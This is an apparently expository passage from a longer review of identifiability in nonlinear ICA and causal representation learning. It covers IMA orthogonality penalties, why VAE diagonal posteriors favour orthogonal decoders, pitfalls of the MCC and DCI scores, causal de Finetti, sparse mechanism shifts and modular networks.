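In a separate test, they trained flows with triangular Jacobians to learn Darmois solutions and measured the contrast of those solutions. It was clearly above 0 for all 1,000 random conformal mixings of two sources, as their theorem predicts. It was also positive for all 50 non-conformal mixings based on polar coordinates, but the smallest value was only 0.01. Errors from an imperfect fit could easily mask a penalty that small.

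### Mixing functions that violate it

Real mixing functions are unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, so Sliwa and colleagues repeated the test with their random networks of rotations and nonlinear curves. The contrast of these networks grows with depth. With five sources, the Darmois solutions had a higher contrast than the true mixing for networks of up to about 10 to 12 layers. In deeper networks, the contrast no longer reliably distinguished the two.

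Recovery followed a similar pattern. With few layers, the MCC of the penalised flows was close to 1 and varied little between runs, but it fell and became more variable as the number of layers grew. From about 10 layers on, the scores with and without the penalty overlapped, although the average was still higher with the penalty. This is good evidence that the method tolerates moderate violations.

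However, the result depends on using rotations. Earlier papers on nonlinear ICA drew each weight independently from a uniform distribution, so the layers also stretched and sheared their inputs. When Sliwa and colleagues did this, Darmois solutions had a lower contrast than the true mixing at every depth tested, from two to five layers, so the penalty favoured the spurious solution. A two-layer network is an ordinary mixing function, and drawing its weights independently gives no reason to think that the sources' influences were tuned to each other.

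To test whether any complexity penalty would help as much as the IMA contrast, Sliwa and colleagues tried L1 and L2 regularization, which penalize the absolute values and the squares of the network's weights. Neither improved the MCC on four-layer mixings, while the IMA penalty raised it substantially.

They also found that the contrast rises during training if there is no penalty. For two sources, the objective at a single point is

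$$\log p_{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{y}) - \log\|\mathbf{j}_1\| - \log\|\mathbf{j}_2\| - (1-\lambda)\log|\sin\theta|,$$

where θ is the angle between the columns of the proposed mixing. If λ is 0, a training step can raise the objective by making the columns more parallel, since log|sin θ| falls steeply as θ approaches 0. Shortening the columns also raises it, and for a fixed area the parallelogram with the shortest sides is a rectangle, which pulls the other way. In the experiments the first effect was stronger. At λ = 1 the term with the angle disappears and only the incentive for short columns is left. This is a plausible account of how training proceeds, but it isn't a statement about the optimum, because all models that fit the data exactly have the same likelihood whatever their angles are.

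### More general mixings and dependent factors

Simon and colleagues ran a larger experiment to accompany their identifiability theorems. They used 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or dependent, and mixing functions that were either conformal or orthogonal in the general sense. For each of these 12 combinations, they trained 30 flows with the penalty and 30 without, for a total of 720 flows.

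To build general orthogonal mixings, they worked with three factors at a time. They transformed the first two using polar, elliptic or parabolic coordinates and added the third as either a separate axis or an angle of rotation. Conformal maps then mixed the blocks together. Each step keeps the columns of the Jacobian orthogonal. For the dependent factors, they passed noise through an untrained network and replaced a quarter of the resulting distribution with a uniform one, so that every combination of values could occur, as their theorem requires.

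All models fitted the data about equally well. The flows trained without a penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while the penalised flows often recovered them almost perfectly. Scores were similar for independent and dependent factors. For six independent factors, the paper gives averages and compares the flows with two kinds of variational autoencoder. The DCI score in the table measures how far each recovered factor helps predict only one true factor, and its best value is 1.

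| Model | MCC | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.89 ± 0.13 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| β-TCVAE (stronger pressure towards independence) | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.17 |

An MCC of 0.71 sounds respectable, but two thoroughly mixed factors already get 0.69. The DCI score shows the failure more clearly.

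With nine factors, recovery got worse. Simon and colleagues explain that training can get stuck in solutions where the space of recovered factors folds onto itself. The columns are then close to orthogonal locally, but the overall arrangement is wrong. They added another loss to keep points near the edge of the data within the expected range of the factors, which they acknowledge requires some prior knowledge about the data. Their proof also starts from the boundary, so it makes sense that errors there harm recovery so much.

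The good results with dependent factors are in one respect better than the theory predicts. The theorem needs a rule against purely joint variation, and the training objective doesn't include that rule. For conformal mixings, the curved grids from the previous section have orthogonal columns and let every combination of values occur. With a flexible enough distribution of factors, they fit the data exactly. They would therefore score just as well as the true factors. If training still finds the true ones, something else must be steering it, perhaps a tendency of the networks towards simple functions. (This is an inference from the objective. Simon and colleagues attribute the recovery to orthogonality.)

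### Why variational autoencoders favour orthogonal influences

In the table, ordinary variational autoencoders (VAEs) do better than flows trained without a penalty, even though neither objective includes a term for orthogonality. Researchers had noticed for years that VAEs often separate factors such as position and size, and in 2019 Rolinek and colleagues proposed that the encoder is the reason. According to *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), they argue that VAEs often switch off latent dimensions they don't need, and that when this happens, a linear approximation of the decoder must have orthogonal Jacobian columns.

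A VAE consists of two networks. The decoder **f** turns factors into an observation and adds Gaussian noise, with variance 1/γ² for every observed variable. The encoder takes an observation and returns a guess at the factors, $q(\mathbf{s} \mid \mathbf{x})$. The ideal guess would be the true posterior $p(\mathbf{s} \mid \mathbf{x})$, the distribution of the factors given the observation, but computing it is usually too expensive. Training therefore maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

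$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\|\,p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})\bigr].$$

KL is the relative entropy, which is 0 only if the guess equals the true posterior. For convenience, most VAEs use a Gaussian guess with a diagonal covariance matrix. The encoder then gives each factor a mean and a variance, but cannot represent correlations between errors in different factors.

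In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) proved what penalty this restriction imposes when the decoder noise is small. A Gaussian approximation is enough to follow the argument.

With little noise, only factor values close to $\mathbf{s}_0 = \mathbf{f}^{-1}(\mathbf{x})$ could have produced the observation. In such a small region the decoder is almost linear and the prior density of the factors is almost constant, so

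$$\log p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\bigl\|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{s}_0)\bigr\|^2.$$

This is the log density of a Gaussian with inverse covariance matrix $\gamma^2\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}^\top\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}$. Its entries are the inner products of the Jacobian's columns, multiplied by $\gamma^2$. If two columns point in similar directions, raising one factor and lowering the other leaves the observation almost unchanged. The true posterior then has tilted elliptical contours, which a Gaussian with diagonal covariance cannot match.

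The next step is to find the best guess without a tilt. Its mean is $\mathbf{s}_0$. If its variances are $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the relative entropy is

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[\gamma^2\|\mathbf{j}_k\|^2\,v_k - 1 - \log v_k\bigr] - \frac12\log\bigl|\gamma^2\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}^\top\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}\bigr|.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $v_k$ to zero gives $v_k = 1/(\gamma^2\|\mathbf{j}_k\|^2)$. After substituting these values, every γ cancels, and what is left is

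$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\|\mathbf{j}_k\| - \log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}| = c_{\mathrm{IMA}}(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{s}_0).$$

The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is the local IMA contrast. With small decoder noise, a VAE therefore maximises almost the same objective as a penalised flow with λ = 1, without computing a Jacobian.

For example, a decoder with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a contrast of 0.347. The true posterior has variances 2/γ² and 1/γ² and a correlation of −0.71 between the factors. The best approximation without a correlation has variances 1/γ² and 1/(2γ²), half the true ones. Its relative entropy to the true posterior is ½ log 2, which is also 0.347, however small the noise is. More training of the encoder can't close this gap, which disappears only if the decoder's columns are orthogonal.

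The proof has to show that these approximations are good enough. Reizinger and colleagues first establish that the mean of the best encoder approaches the inverse of the decoder as the noise vanishes, which earlier work had assumed. They then show that the error in the ELBO formula shrinks at least as fast as 1/γ². They assume that the encoder can represent any function it needs, that the decoder is invertible and smooth with bounded derivatives, and that there are as many observed variables as factors, which isn't true of images.

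An even simpler encoder would use a single variance for all factors. By the same calculation, the gap could then close only if all columns were orthogonal and had the same length, which would make the decoder conformal. Reizinger and colleagues conjecture that such a VAE would recover the factors of a conformal mixing, for which identifiability theorems exist.

### Experiments and limits of the derivation

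To test the formula, Reizinger and colleagues fixed a decoder with a positive contrast and trained only the encoder. As they reduced the noise, the ELBO approached the penalised log-likelihood rather than the plain one, contrary to an earlier claim by Nielsen and colleagues. They also trained complete VAEs on conformal mixings of three sources. VAEs with less noise had a lower contrast and a higher MCC. When they added a linear map that broke the orthogonality of the true mixing, the MCC fell.

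They also trained a VAE on images of simple shapes that varied in four factors. In the best model, the correlations with the true factors were 0.996 and 0.989 for horizontal and vertical position, 0.989 for colour and 0.933 for size. These scores are high for a model trained without labels, but the test conditions were favourable. They left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because symmetric shapes make it ambiguous. They also chose this kind of data because earlier work suggested it roughly satisfies the orthogonality condition, and they suspect this choice explains their success.

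Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, analyses VAEs without assuming that the noise is small. With Gaussian guesses, the ELBO is at its maximum when their covariance matrix **Σ** satisfies

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1} = \mathbf{I} + \frac{\gamma^2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}^\top\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}} - (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{s}))^\top\mathbf{H}\bigr].$$

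**H** contains the second derivatives of the decoder. The number β is 1 in an ordinary VAE, and β-VAEs use other values to change how strongly training pulls the guesses towards the prior. If **Σ** is diagonal and the equation holds, the average on the right must be diagonal. But an average can be diagonal even if the columns are not orthogonal at each point, and the second-derivative term can cancel part of the first term. So the encoder favours orthogonality only on average over the region each guess covers.

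This exposes a tension with practice. Raising β has the same effect in the equation as adding noise, and the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues extends to β-VAEs only when γ/√β becomes large. Yet, as Allen notes, VAEs often separate factors better with β above 1, which moves them away from that limit. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether their regime matches common practice. For images, it may be closer than the noise level suggests, because the width of the posterior depends on γ²‖**j**‖² and a factor that changes many pixels has a long column. (That is an inference from the formula for the variances.)

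For Allen too, separate factors require more than orthogonal columns. The length of each column must also not depend on the other factors. Polar coordinates fail this second condition because changing the angle has a larger effect at a larger radius. Allen proves that both conditions hold exactly when the density of the noise-free observations splits into independent one-dimensional parts, one for each factor. He argues that diagonal encoders also favour the second condition, but only to a first approximation.

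Linear decoders make the effect of the diagonal encoder easy to see. With a full covariance matrix, a linear VAE can rotate its factors arbitrarily without any change in the objective. With a diagonal one, it has to align them with the principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. Allen counts this as successful separation, and for Gaussian data the components are indeed independent. But they need not be the factors that generated the data. For the two microphones from the first section, with voices of equal variance, the true columns point 45 and 18 degrees away from the first microphone's axis. The first principal component points 30 degrees away, between the two voices. A linear VAE with a Gaussian prior would return roughly a sum and a difference of the speakers, even for non-Gaussian voices that linear ICA would separate. (The angles are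 a new calculation.)

### Removing the diagonal posterior

If VAEs separate factors because their encoder is diagonal, a more flexible encoder should make them worse at it. Simon and colleagues tested this with β-VAEs on two standard image datasets, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3DShapes (coloured objects in a room). They replaced the encoder's diagonal Gaussian with a normalising flow, which can represent tilted and curved posteriors, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. The table gives averages over 10 runs. The FactorVAE score is a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying which factor was held fixed in a batch of images.

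| Data and score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites, FactorVAE score | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| 3DShapes, DCI | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| 3DShapes, FactorVAE score | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |

The drop on 3DShapes is large. Scores on dSprites had less room to fall, since the ordinary β-VAE already separated the factors badly. Scores on 3DShapes varied a lot between runs of the same diagonal model, so a diagonal encoder doesn't guarantee a good result.

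Simon and colleagues argue that the change isolates orthogonality, because the objective still contains the same pressure towards independent factors, and if independence were enough, the more flexible model should have done better. This is a fair argument against explanations based on independence alone, but the flow changes more than the tilt of the posterior. It gives the encoder extra layers, which may make training harder. It can also change how many latent dimensions the model uses and how much information each one carries, since β-VAEs trade that information against accurate reconstruction. Such changes affect DCI scores whether or not the decoder's columns are orthogonal.

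A Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix would be a closer comparison, because it adds only correlations between the latent variables. Allen makes that comparison for linear decoders, where both versions fit the data but only the diagonal one aligns its factors with the independent directions. It would also be useful to keep the flow posterior and add an explicit IMA penalty. If the scores recovered, the missing orthogonality would be the likely cause of the drop. Measuring the IMA contrast of the trained decoders would help too, because the reported comparison contains only recovery scores.

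Results from the other models in the same experiment suggest that independence matters too. β-TCVAE has a diagonal posterior like the β-VAE but penalises dependence between factors more strongly. Its DCI score on dSprites was 0.30, compared with 0.19 for the β-VAE.

### What data built to satisfy the condition can show

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a mixing function with orthogonal columns and then trained a model to favor orthogonal columns. This is a reasonable way to test a theorem. The results show that ordinary training can find the right solution among the many that fit, which no identifiability theorem guarantees, and that training on likelihood alone does not find it. They also show where training fails, as with nine factors.

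It cannot show that the factors behind photographs or recordings have orthogonal influences. Data from a random mixing network come closer to testing this, because nobody designs the network to have orthogonal columns. But the results depended on whether the network's weights were rotations, so even a "random" mixing function can suit the method or make it fail. The image collections are intermediate cases. Their creators chose factors such as position, size and colour because people find them distinct, and rendered them without most of the complications of real scenes.

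### When the scores themselves mislead

The experiments also rely on the recovery scores, and Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that all the common ones can fail. They built encoders by hand instead of training them, so they knew in advance which should score well.

The MCC can give a high score to a wrong encoder when the true factors are correlated. In an example constructed for this report, each recovered factor is one true factor plus half of the other. The Pearson correlation between each recovered factor and its main true factor is 0.89 if the true factors are uncorrelated. It rises to 0.99 if they have a correlation of 0.9, although the encoder is just as wrong. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a linear encoder that mixes the factors approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors does. DCI, by contrast, can give a low score to a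 correct encoder when the factors are correlated.

This matters for the claim that flows recover dependent factors as well as independent ones, because an equally high MCC could hide a worse recovery when the factors are dependent. Simon and colleagues also report the nonlinear Amari distance, which compares Jacobians and so doesn't reward correlation between the factors. The penalised flows did better by that measure too, so their advantage is probably not entirely an artefact.

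The MCC can also be high even when factors are missing. It covers only matched pairs, so an encoder that keeps one factor and discards all the others can get a perfect 1. Flows cannot discard factors because they are invertible, but VAEs can, by switching dimensions off.

With few samples, even noise gets a high MCC. Joshi and colleagues computed the MCC for a random code that was unrelated to the factors and had half as many dimensions as samples, and got 0.83. They estimate that the score of noise grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for m recovered dimensions and n samples. For nine dimensions and 10,000 samples that is about 0.02, which is too small to matter for the flow experiments. It matters much more for large pretrained models, where a representation can have thousands of dimensions and researchers may have only a few hundred labelled examples.

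## What else can independent mechanisms mean for a learned representation?

Requiring orthogonal columns is one way to turn the ICM principle into a constraint on a learned representation. Other proposals restrict the mixing function differently, restrict how the distribution may change between data sets, or divide the network into modules. They differ in which parts of the original principle they keep and in what counts as a mechanism.

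### Four other criteria for the mixing function

Matthes and colleagues define factors by how they act on the observations, and allow them to have almost any joint distribution. A factor can also have several dimensions. In a picture of several objects, for example, one factor might comprise the position, shape and colour of a single object. They propose four criteria for independence between such factors:

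1. Disjoint effects: no observed variable responds to more than one factor.
2. Mutual non-inclusion: two factors may affect some of the same variables, but each also affects some that the other does not.
3. Sparsity gap: the Jacobian has strictly fewer nonzero entries when its columns belong to the true factors than when they belong to mixtures of them.
4. Vanishing cross-derivatives: all derivatives of some chosen order that involve two different factors are zero.

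If the mixing function's second-order cross-derivatives are zero, changing one factor does not alter the effect of another, and the function is a sum with one term per factor. The random nonlinear functions that Ghosh and colleagues built for their theorem have this form.

Disjoint effects imply the other three criteria and orthogonality, but orthogonality implies none of the four. For example, polar coordinates have orthogonal columns, but the distance and the angle each affect both observations, and the effect of the angle depends on the distance.

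A small example with two factors and four pixels shows how columns can be orthogonal and still overlap. Suppose the mixing is linear, with the Jacobian

$$\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product of the columns is 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, although both factors change the two middle pixels. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives new columns that are, apart from a common scale, the sum and the difference of the old ones, (2, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2, −2). These are also orthogonal and have six nonzero entries in total, as before. Mutual non-inclusion holds for both pairs of columns, and all second derivatives vanish for both because the mixing is linear. None of the criteria therefore distinguishes the true factors from the rotated ones.

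If each factor also changes one pixel of its own, a sparsity gap appears. The true columns then have eight nonzero entries, and any mixture has at least nine, because a mixture cannot cancel the pixels that only one factor affects. (The example is new.)

### What the criteria recover

Each criterion has its own identifiability theorem. The theorem assumes that the true and learned mixing functions both satisfy the criterion, and that no true factor splits into smaller parts that also satisfy it. Each learned factor then corresponds to one true factor, up to the order of the factors and an invertible transformation within each one. The proofs show that if a true factor were spread over two learned ones, the independence of the learned factors would split the true factor into independent parts, contradicting the second assumption.

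Without the requirement about splitting, a model could recombine the parts. Suppose one two-dimensional factor contains the brightness of two lamps in opposite corners of a picture. A model could assign one of the lamps to a different object's factor without violating disjoint effects.

Two of the theorems need further conditions, and the four-pixel example shows why. The theorem for mutual non-inclusion requires a learned factor that mixes several true ones to affect every pixel that any of them affects. The rotated factors violate this, because the 1 and the −1 cancel at the third pixel. Matthes and colleagues expect such cancellations to be rare if the mixing is sufficiently nonlinear. For vanishing cross-derivatives, they require each factor to have a higher-order effect that no combination of the other factors' effects and lower-order derivatives can reproduce.

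These theorems do without the statistical assumptions that orthogonality needs, but ordinary images often violate their criteria:

| Criterion | What breaks it in an image |
|---|---|
| Disjoint effects | Shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion |
| Mutual non-inclusion | An object that changes only pixels that another also changes, such as one visible solely through its reflection |
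| Sparsity gap | Large overlaps (for one-dimensional factors, at least half of the affected pixels) |
| Vanishing second cross-derivatives | Shadows, reflections and partial occlusion, and transparency unless the colours add exactly |

A lamp that lights the whole scene violates all four. It changes every pixel, including those that the objects change, and a brighter lamp increases the effect of moving an object. Orthogonality can still hold in such a scene.

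Criteria based on which pixels each factor changes also separate objects better than they separate an object's properties. The colour and size of a disc affect many of the same pixels, so a criterion that requires factors to affect disjoint sets of pixels treats them as one factor. In a picture of a single shape, this criterion would find one factor, whereas IMA is meant to separate position, size and colour.

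The sparsity gap is also impractical to optimise directly, because that requires counting nonzero entries over all possible mixtures. Matthes and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data, with a smoother penalty. This penalty multiplies the strengths of each observed variable's responses to two factors, then adds up the products. On synthetic data with two, three or five factors, it worked well if the factors' effects overlapped little. With more overlap, training was more likely to get stuck in a bad solution.

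Disjoint effects and vanishing cross-derivatives resemble the ICM principle's claim that mechanisms can change separately. Changing one factor leaves the other factors' pixels unchanged if effects are disjoint, and leaves the other factors' effects unchanged if second-order cross-derivatives vanish. However, disjoint effects share information, because knowing which pixels one factor affects rules them out for every other factor. If two factors each affected 1,000 of 10,000 pixels, chosen independently at random, they would share about 100, and the chance of sharing none would be negligible. Mutual non-inclusion and the sparsity gap would almost certainly hold, so these two weaker criteria better fit the idea of independently chosen effects. Real objects don't affect random pixels, though, and there is a physical reason for solid objects to have separate effects, since they can't occupy the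 same space.

### Separating content from style

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies orthogonality to two groups of factors, content and style, instead of to single factors. It starts from images in several domains, such as white digits on orange and green digits on black. The content (here, the digit) has the same distribution in every domain, while the style (here, the colours) does not. Each image has a domain label, but nobody has matched images with the same content across domains.

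Differential independence requires all directions in which small changes of content move the image to be orthogonal to all those in which small changes of style move it. Two content directions, or two style directions, can meet at any angle. With ten content variables and five style variables, this gives 50 equations at each point, compared with 105 if the directions for all 15 variables had to be orthogonal to each other. Style may also depend statistically on content, as lighting depends on the shapes in a scene.

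The content can be recovered without orthogonality. The learned content must have the same distribution in every domain, and if the styles differ enough between domains, the distribution of anything that depends on style will vary. The learned content is therefore an invertible function of the true content.

Recovering the style requires orthogonality, because without it a learned style variable could contain some content. Changing the true style doesn't change the learned content, so it must move the image in the directions of the learned style. If the true and learned styles have the same number of dimensions, their directions coincide. The content directions are orthogonal to the style directions in both models, so the true and learned content directions coincide too. Changing the true content therefore leaves the learned style unchanged.

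If the true directions are not quite orthogonal, the content is still recoverable, but some of it leaks into the learned style. For example, with one content direction and one style direction 80 degrees apart instead of 90, about 17% of the content's movement appears as style. Timilsina and colleagues prove a general bound on this leakage, which also depends on how strongly the content and the learned style affect the image. They implement the condition in an image generator by probing its Jacobian in random directions, which avoids computing the full matrix.

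This method combines two readings of the principle. Orthogonality applies to the mixing function, as in IMA. The content stays stable while the styles change, which is an instance of separate change and is enough to recover the content.

### Changes that affect few mechanisms

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* applies the idea that mechanisms change separately to data from different settings, and calls the resulting hypothesis sparse mechanism shift. The hypothesis is that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few factors of the causal factorisation. In other factorisations, the same change tends to affect many factors at once.

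In the earlier example of high and low cities, only the share of high cities differs between the two countries. In the backward factorisation, the share of cold cities changes (from 50% to 26%), and so does the probability that a cold city is high.

Sparsity doesn't follow from the ICM principle alone. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms that change independently. If each changes with probability 0.1 between two data sets, one changes on average. If the probability is 0.9, nine change on average, although the mechanisms are just as independent. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) therefore assumes both that shifts are independent and that each mechanism differs between two data sets with probability below one half. Under these assumptions, if two variables shift together in many comparisons, this points to a hidden influence on both.

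Researchers can apply the same idea to latent variables. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) models the latent variables behind social surveys and gives each variable's mechanism a small prior probability of shifting in a new domain.

Sparse shifts also shorten descriptions. In the example with high and low cities, a causal model of ten countries needs two numbers for the shared mechanism and one per country for the altitudes, 12 in total. A backward model needs three numbers per country, or 30. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* builds on this connection to study how a learner could gain causal knowledge even where the assumptions of identifiability theorems are unrealistic.

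### Giving independence a statistical meaning

*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) extends statistical independence to mechanisms by considering many environments, such as hospitals or countries, each with its own version of the mechanisms. The parameters of a mechanism then vary across environments like a random variable.

The starting point is exchangeable data, whose joint distribution does not depend on the order of the observations. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, because each toss gives evidence about the bias. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables behaves as if someone had first drawn a parameter at random and then drawn each observation independently given that parameter.

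Guo and colleagues extend this to pairs $(X_n, Y_n)$. They add one condition for every n:

$$(Y_1,\dots,Y_n) \perp\!\!\!\perp X_{n+1} \;\mid\; (X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

The symbol ⫫ stands for statistical independence. If the pairs are exchangeable and satisfy the condition, their joint distribution has the form

$$p(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_N,y_N) = \int\!\!\int \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n,\psi)\,p(x_n \mid \theta)\;d\mu(\theta)\,d\nu(\psi).$$

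The parameter θ determines the distribution of the cause, and ψ determines the mechanism that produces the effect. They are statistically independent, with separate distributions μ and ν. For example, if symptoms cause diagnoses in a hospital, the condition means that once a patient's own symptoms are known, another patient's symptoms do not help predict the first patient's diagnosis.

The condition usually fails in the wrong causal direction. Suppose half of all countries resemble the first country in the earlier example, where 50% of cities are high, and half resemble the second, where 10% are. Someone who knows only that a city is cold should give a 63% probability that it is high. If they learn that another city in the same country is cold too, the probability rises to 70%, because the country is now more likely to have many high cities. If the other city is warm, it falls to 59%. In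 the causal direction, a high city is cold with probability 0.8 whatever the altitude of the other city. (These probabilities are a new calculation.)

For more than two variables, the theorem gives one independent parameter per mechanism. Guo and colleagues prove that the whole causal graph is then identifiable from exchangeable data if the distribution is faithful to the graph. They prove the theorem for variables with finitely many values and conjecture that it also holds for continuous ones. The theorem cannot be used to distinguish between models with hidden common causes.

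This version keeps both separate change and the absence of shared information, but it interprets them across environments. A single heated house provides only one value for the controller's setting and one for the insulation, which isn't enough to tell whether the two are statistically dependent. If installers tune the controller to the insulation in every house, the two parameters are dependent across houses, and data from many houses can reveal that dependence. The theorem translates the independence of mechanisms into a condition on the data, but it does not show that real mechanisms are independent, and the condition may turn out to be false.

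### From exchangeable data to latent factors

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, show that, assuming faithfulness, the causal direction between two variables can be identified even if only one of the two parameters varies between environments. They call it cause variability when only the distribution of the cause changes, and mechanism variability when only the mechanism changes. If neither changes, all the data come from one distribution and the direction remains undetermined.

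The same framework covers ICA, with the latent factors as the cause and the observations as the effect. Variability across recordings helps identify these factors. For example, linear ICA cannot separate two speakers in a single recording if their signals are Gaussian with equal variance. But if one speaker is twice as loud in a second recording, the round cloud of source values is stretched along that speaker's axis, and a researcher can identify both axes by comparing the recordings.

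Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed in 2016, does something similar for nonlinear mixing. It divides the data into segments, and the sources' distributions change between segments while the mixing function stays the same. For d sources, the theorem requires at least d + 1 segments, and the sources' parameters must not all change together. For example, if two speakers always get louder by the same factor, the segments don't provide enough information to separate them. The Jacobian of the mixing function need not have orthogonal columns.

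Reizinger and colleagues recast this result as a case of cause variability and prove a version with mechanism variability. A recording is the same whether the speaker talks twice as loudly or the room amplifies their voice by a factor of two, so one can attribute the change to the source or to the mixing. For brain scans, they compare patients with different conditions (cause variability) with one patient scanned by several methods (mechanism variability). This example fits the theorem only loosely, because the theorem covers only changes that act on each source separately before a common mixing, and different scanning methods could change the mixing in other ways.

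Combining the two problems can also reduce the number of environments needed. One method may require d + 1 environments to recover the sources, and another may require d more to recover the d latent causal variables and their graph. Reizinger and colleagues prove that d + 1 environments are enough for both tasks under further conditions on the sources and interventions. With five causal variables, that would be 6 environments instead of 11.

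These methods allow more general mixing functions than IMA but need more informative data. IMA was designed for a single unlabelled data set, where nobody can observe which mechanisms change. Identifiability theorems do not specify which task to train the model on. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined causal constraints with training tasks such as reconstructing an image, predicting masked parts of it, or matching different views of it. How well the constraints worked depended strongly on the task.

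### Building modules into the network

Before IMA, researchers had tried to reproduce independent mechanisms in a network's architecture. In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) trained ten small networks, called experts, to undo ten transformations of handwritten digits, without information about which transformation had produced each image. The transformations were shifts in eight directions, contrast inversion and added noise.

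Every image went to all ten experts. Another network, trained to distinguish their outputs from untransformed digits, scored the results, and only the expert with the highest score learned from that image. An expert that was slightly better at removing noise therefore trained on more noisy images. In 7 of 10 runs, each expert ended up undoing exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert undid two transformations and one undid none. A standard digit classifier was 99% accurate on untransformed digits but only 40% accurate on transformed ones. After the experts processed the transformed digits, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 99%. The experts could also undo the transformations on letters from other alphabets, which they had not seen in training.

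The specialisation depended on how the experts were initialised. They began by approximately copying their input. When they started from random weights instead, only 1 of 10 runs gave good results, because one expert could win many kinds of image early on and the others could not catch up.

Parascandolo and colleagues do not measure or penalise dependence between the experts. They argue that competition leads to specialisation because getting better at one transformation does not help with another if the mechanisms share no information. Their transformations fit this argument only loosely. A program that shifts an image to the left needs only a small change to shift it to the right, so the short descriptions of the eight shifts are mostly the same. In a run with only six experts, one handled the left, upper-left and lower-left shifts. Specialisation therefore does not show that the mechanisms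 are algorithmically independent.

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) extends competition to sequences such as videos. It divides a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every time step, into modules with separate parameters. At each step, the modules compete for the input. Only the winners update their state, and they can then read from the other modules. The model is meant for systems whose parts evolve separately except for occasional interactions, such as two balls that sometimes collide. An ordinary recurrent network can represent such a system, but keeping ten processes completely separate would require 90% of its internal connections to be exactly zero.

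Goyal and colleagues apply independence to the modules' parameters, not to the variables the modules process. Adapting one module should not require adapting another. This applies the principle's claim about separate change to the learned network. They note that they use "mechanism" both for processes in the world and for the modules that model them. Even if the processes are independent, training may not assign one module to each.

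### Do modular networks specialise?

In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested that assignment on about 20,000 models. They generated data using 2 to 32 known rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules. In one version they assigned every rule to its own module, while in others the network had to learn the assignment during training.

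Networks given the correct assignment of modules to rules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that learned the assignment were often only slightly better than an undivided network. Ordinary training did not find the correct assignment. Some modules went unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Selecting modules by the rule alone helped a little but didn't solve the problem.

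*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), a theoretical analysis, similarly concludes that modules lead to systematic generalisation in the networks it studies only if the architecture perfectly separates the parts of the task that combine systematically from those that do not. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also finds that separating modules' connections does not give the modules meaningful roles. Its method makes groups of neurons compete for inputs, which produces groups that respond to particular classes, with almost no loss of accuracy.

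Large language models provide evidence at a much larger scale. Many use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that these experts perform narrow tasks, such as completing word endings in early layers or retrieving knowledge about a subject in deeper ones. Specialisation varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) examines how two base models route Hebrew and English text, and finds that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model were used disproportionately for one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

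Modules can also form in networks without built-in divisions. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that training a network on several tasks under a sparsity constraint produces compact parts for particular tasks, alongside computation that the tasks share. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for modules in combinations of neurons, because each neuron may take part in several tasks even if the tasks use separate directions in the space of neural activity. It tests these modules by removing them and observing which abilities suffer.

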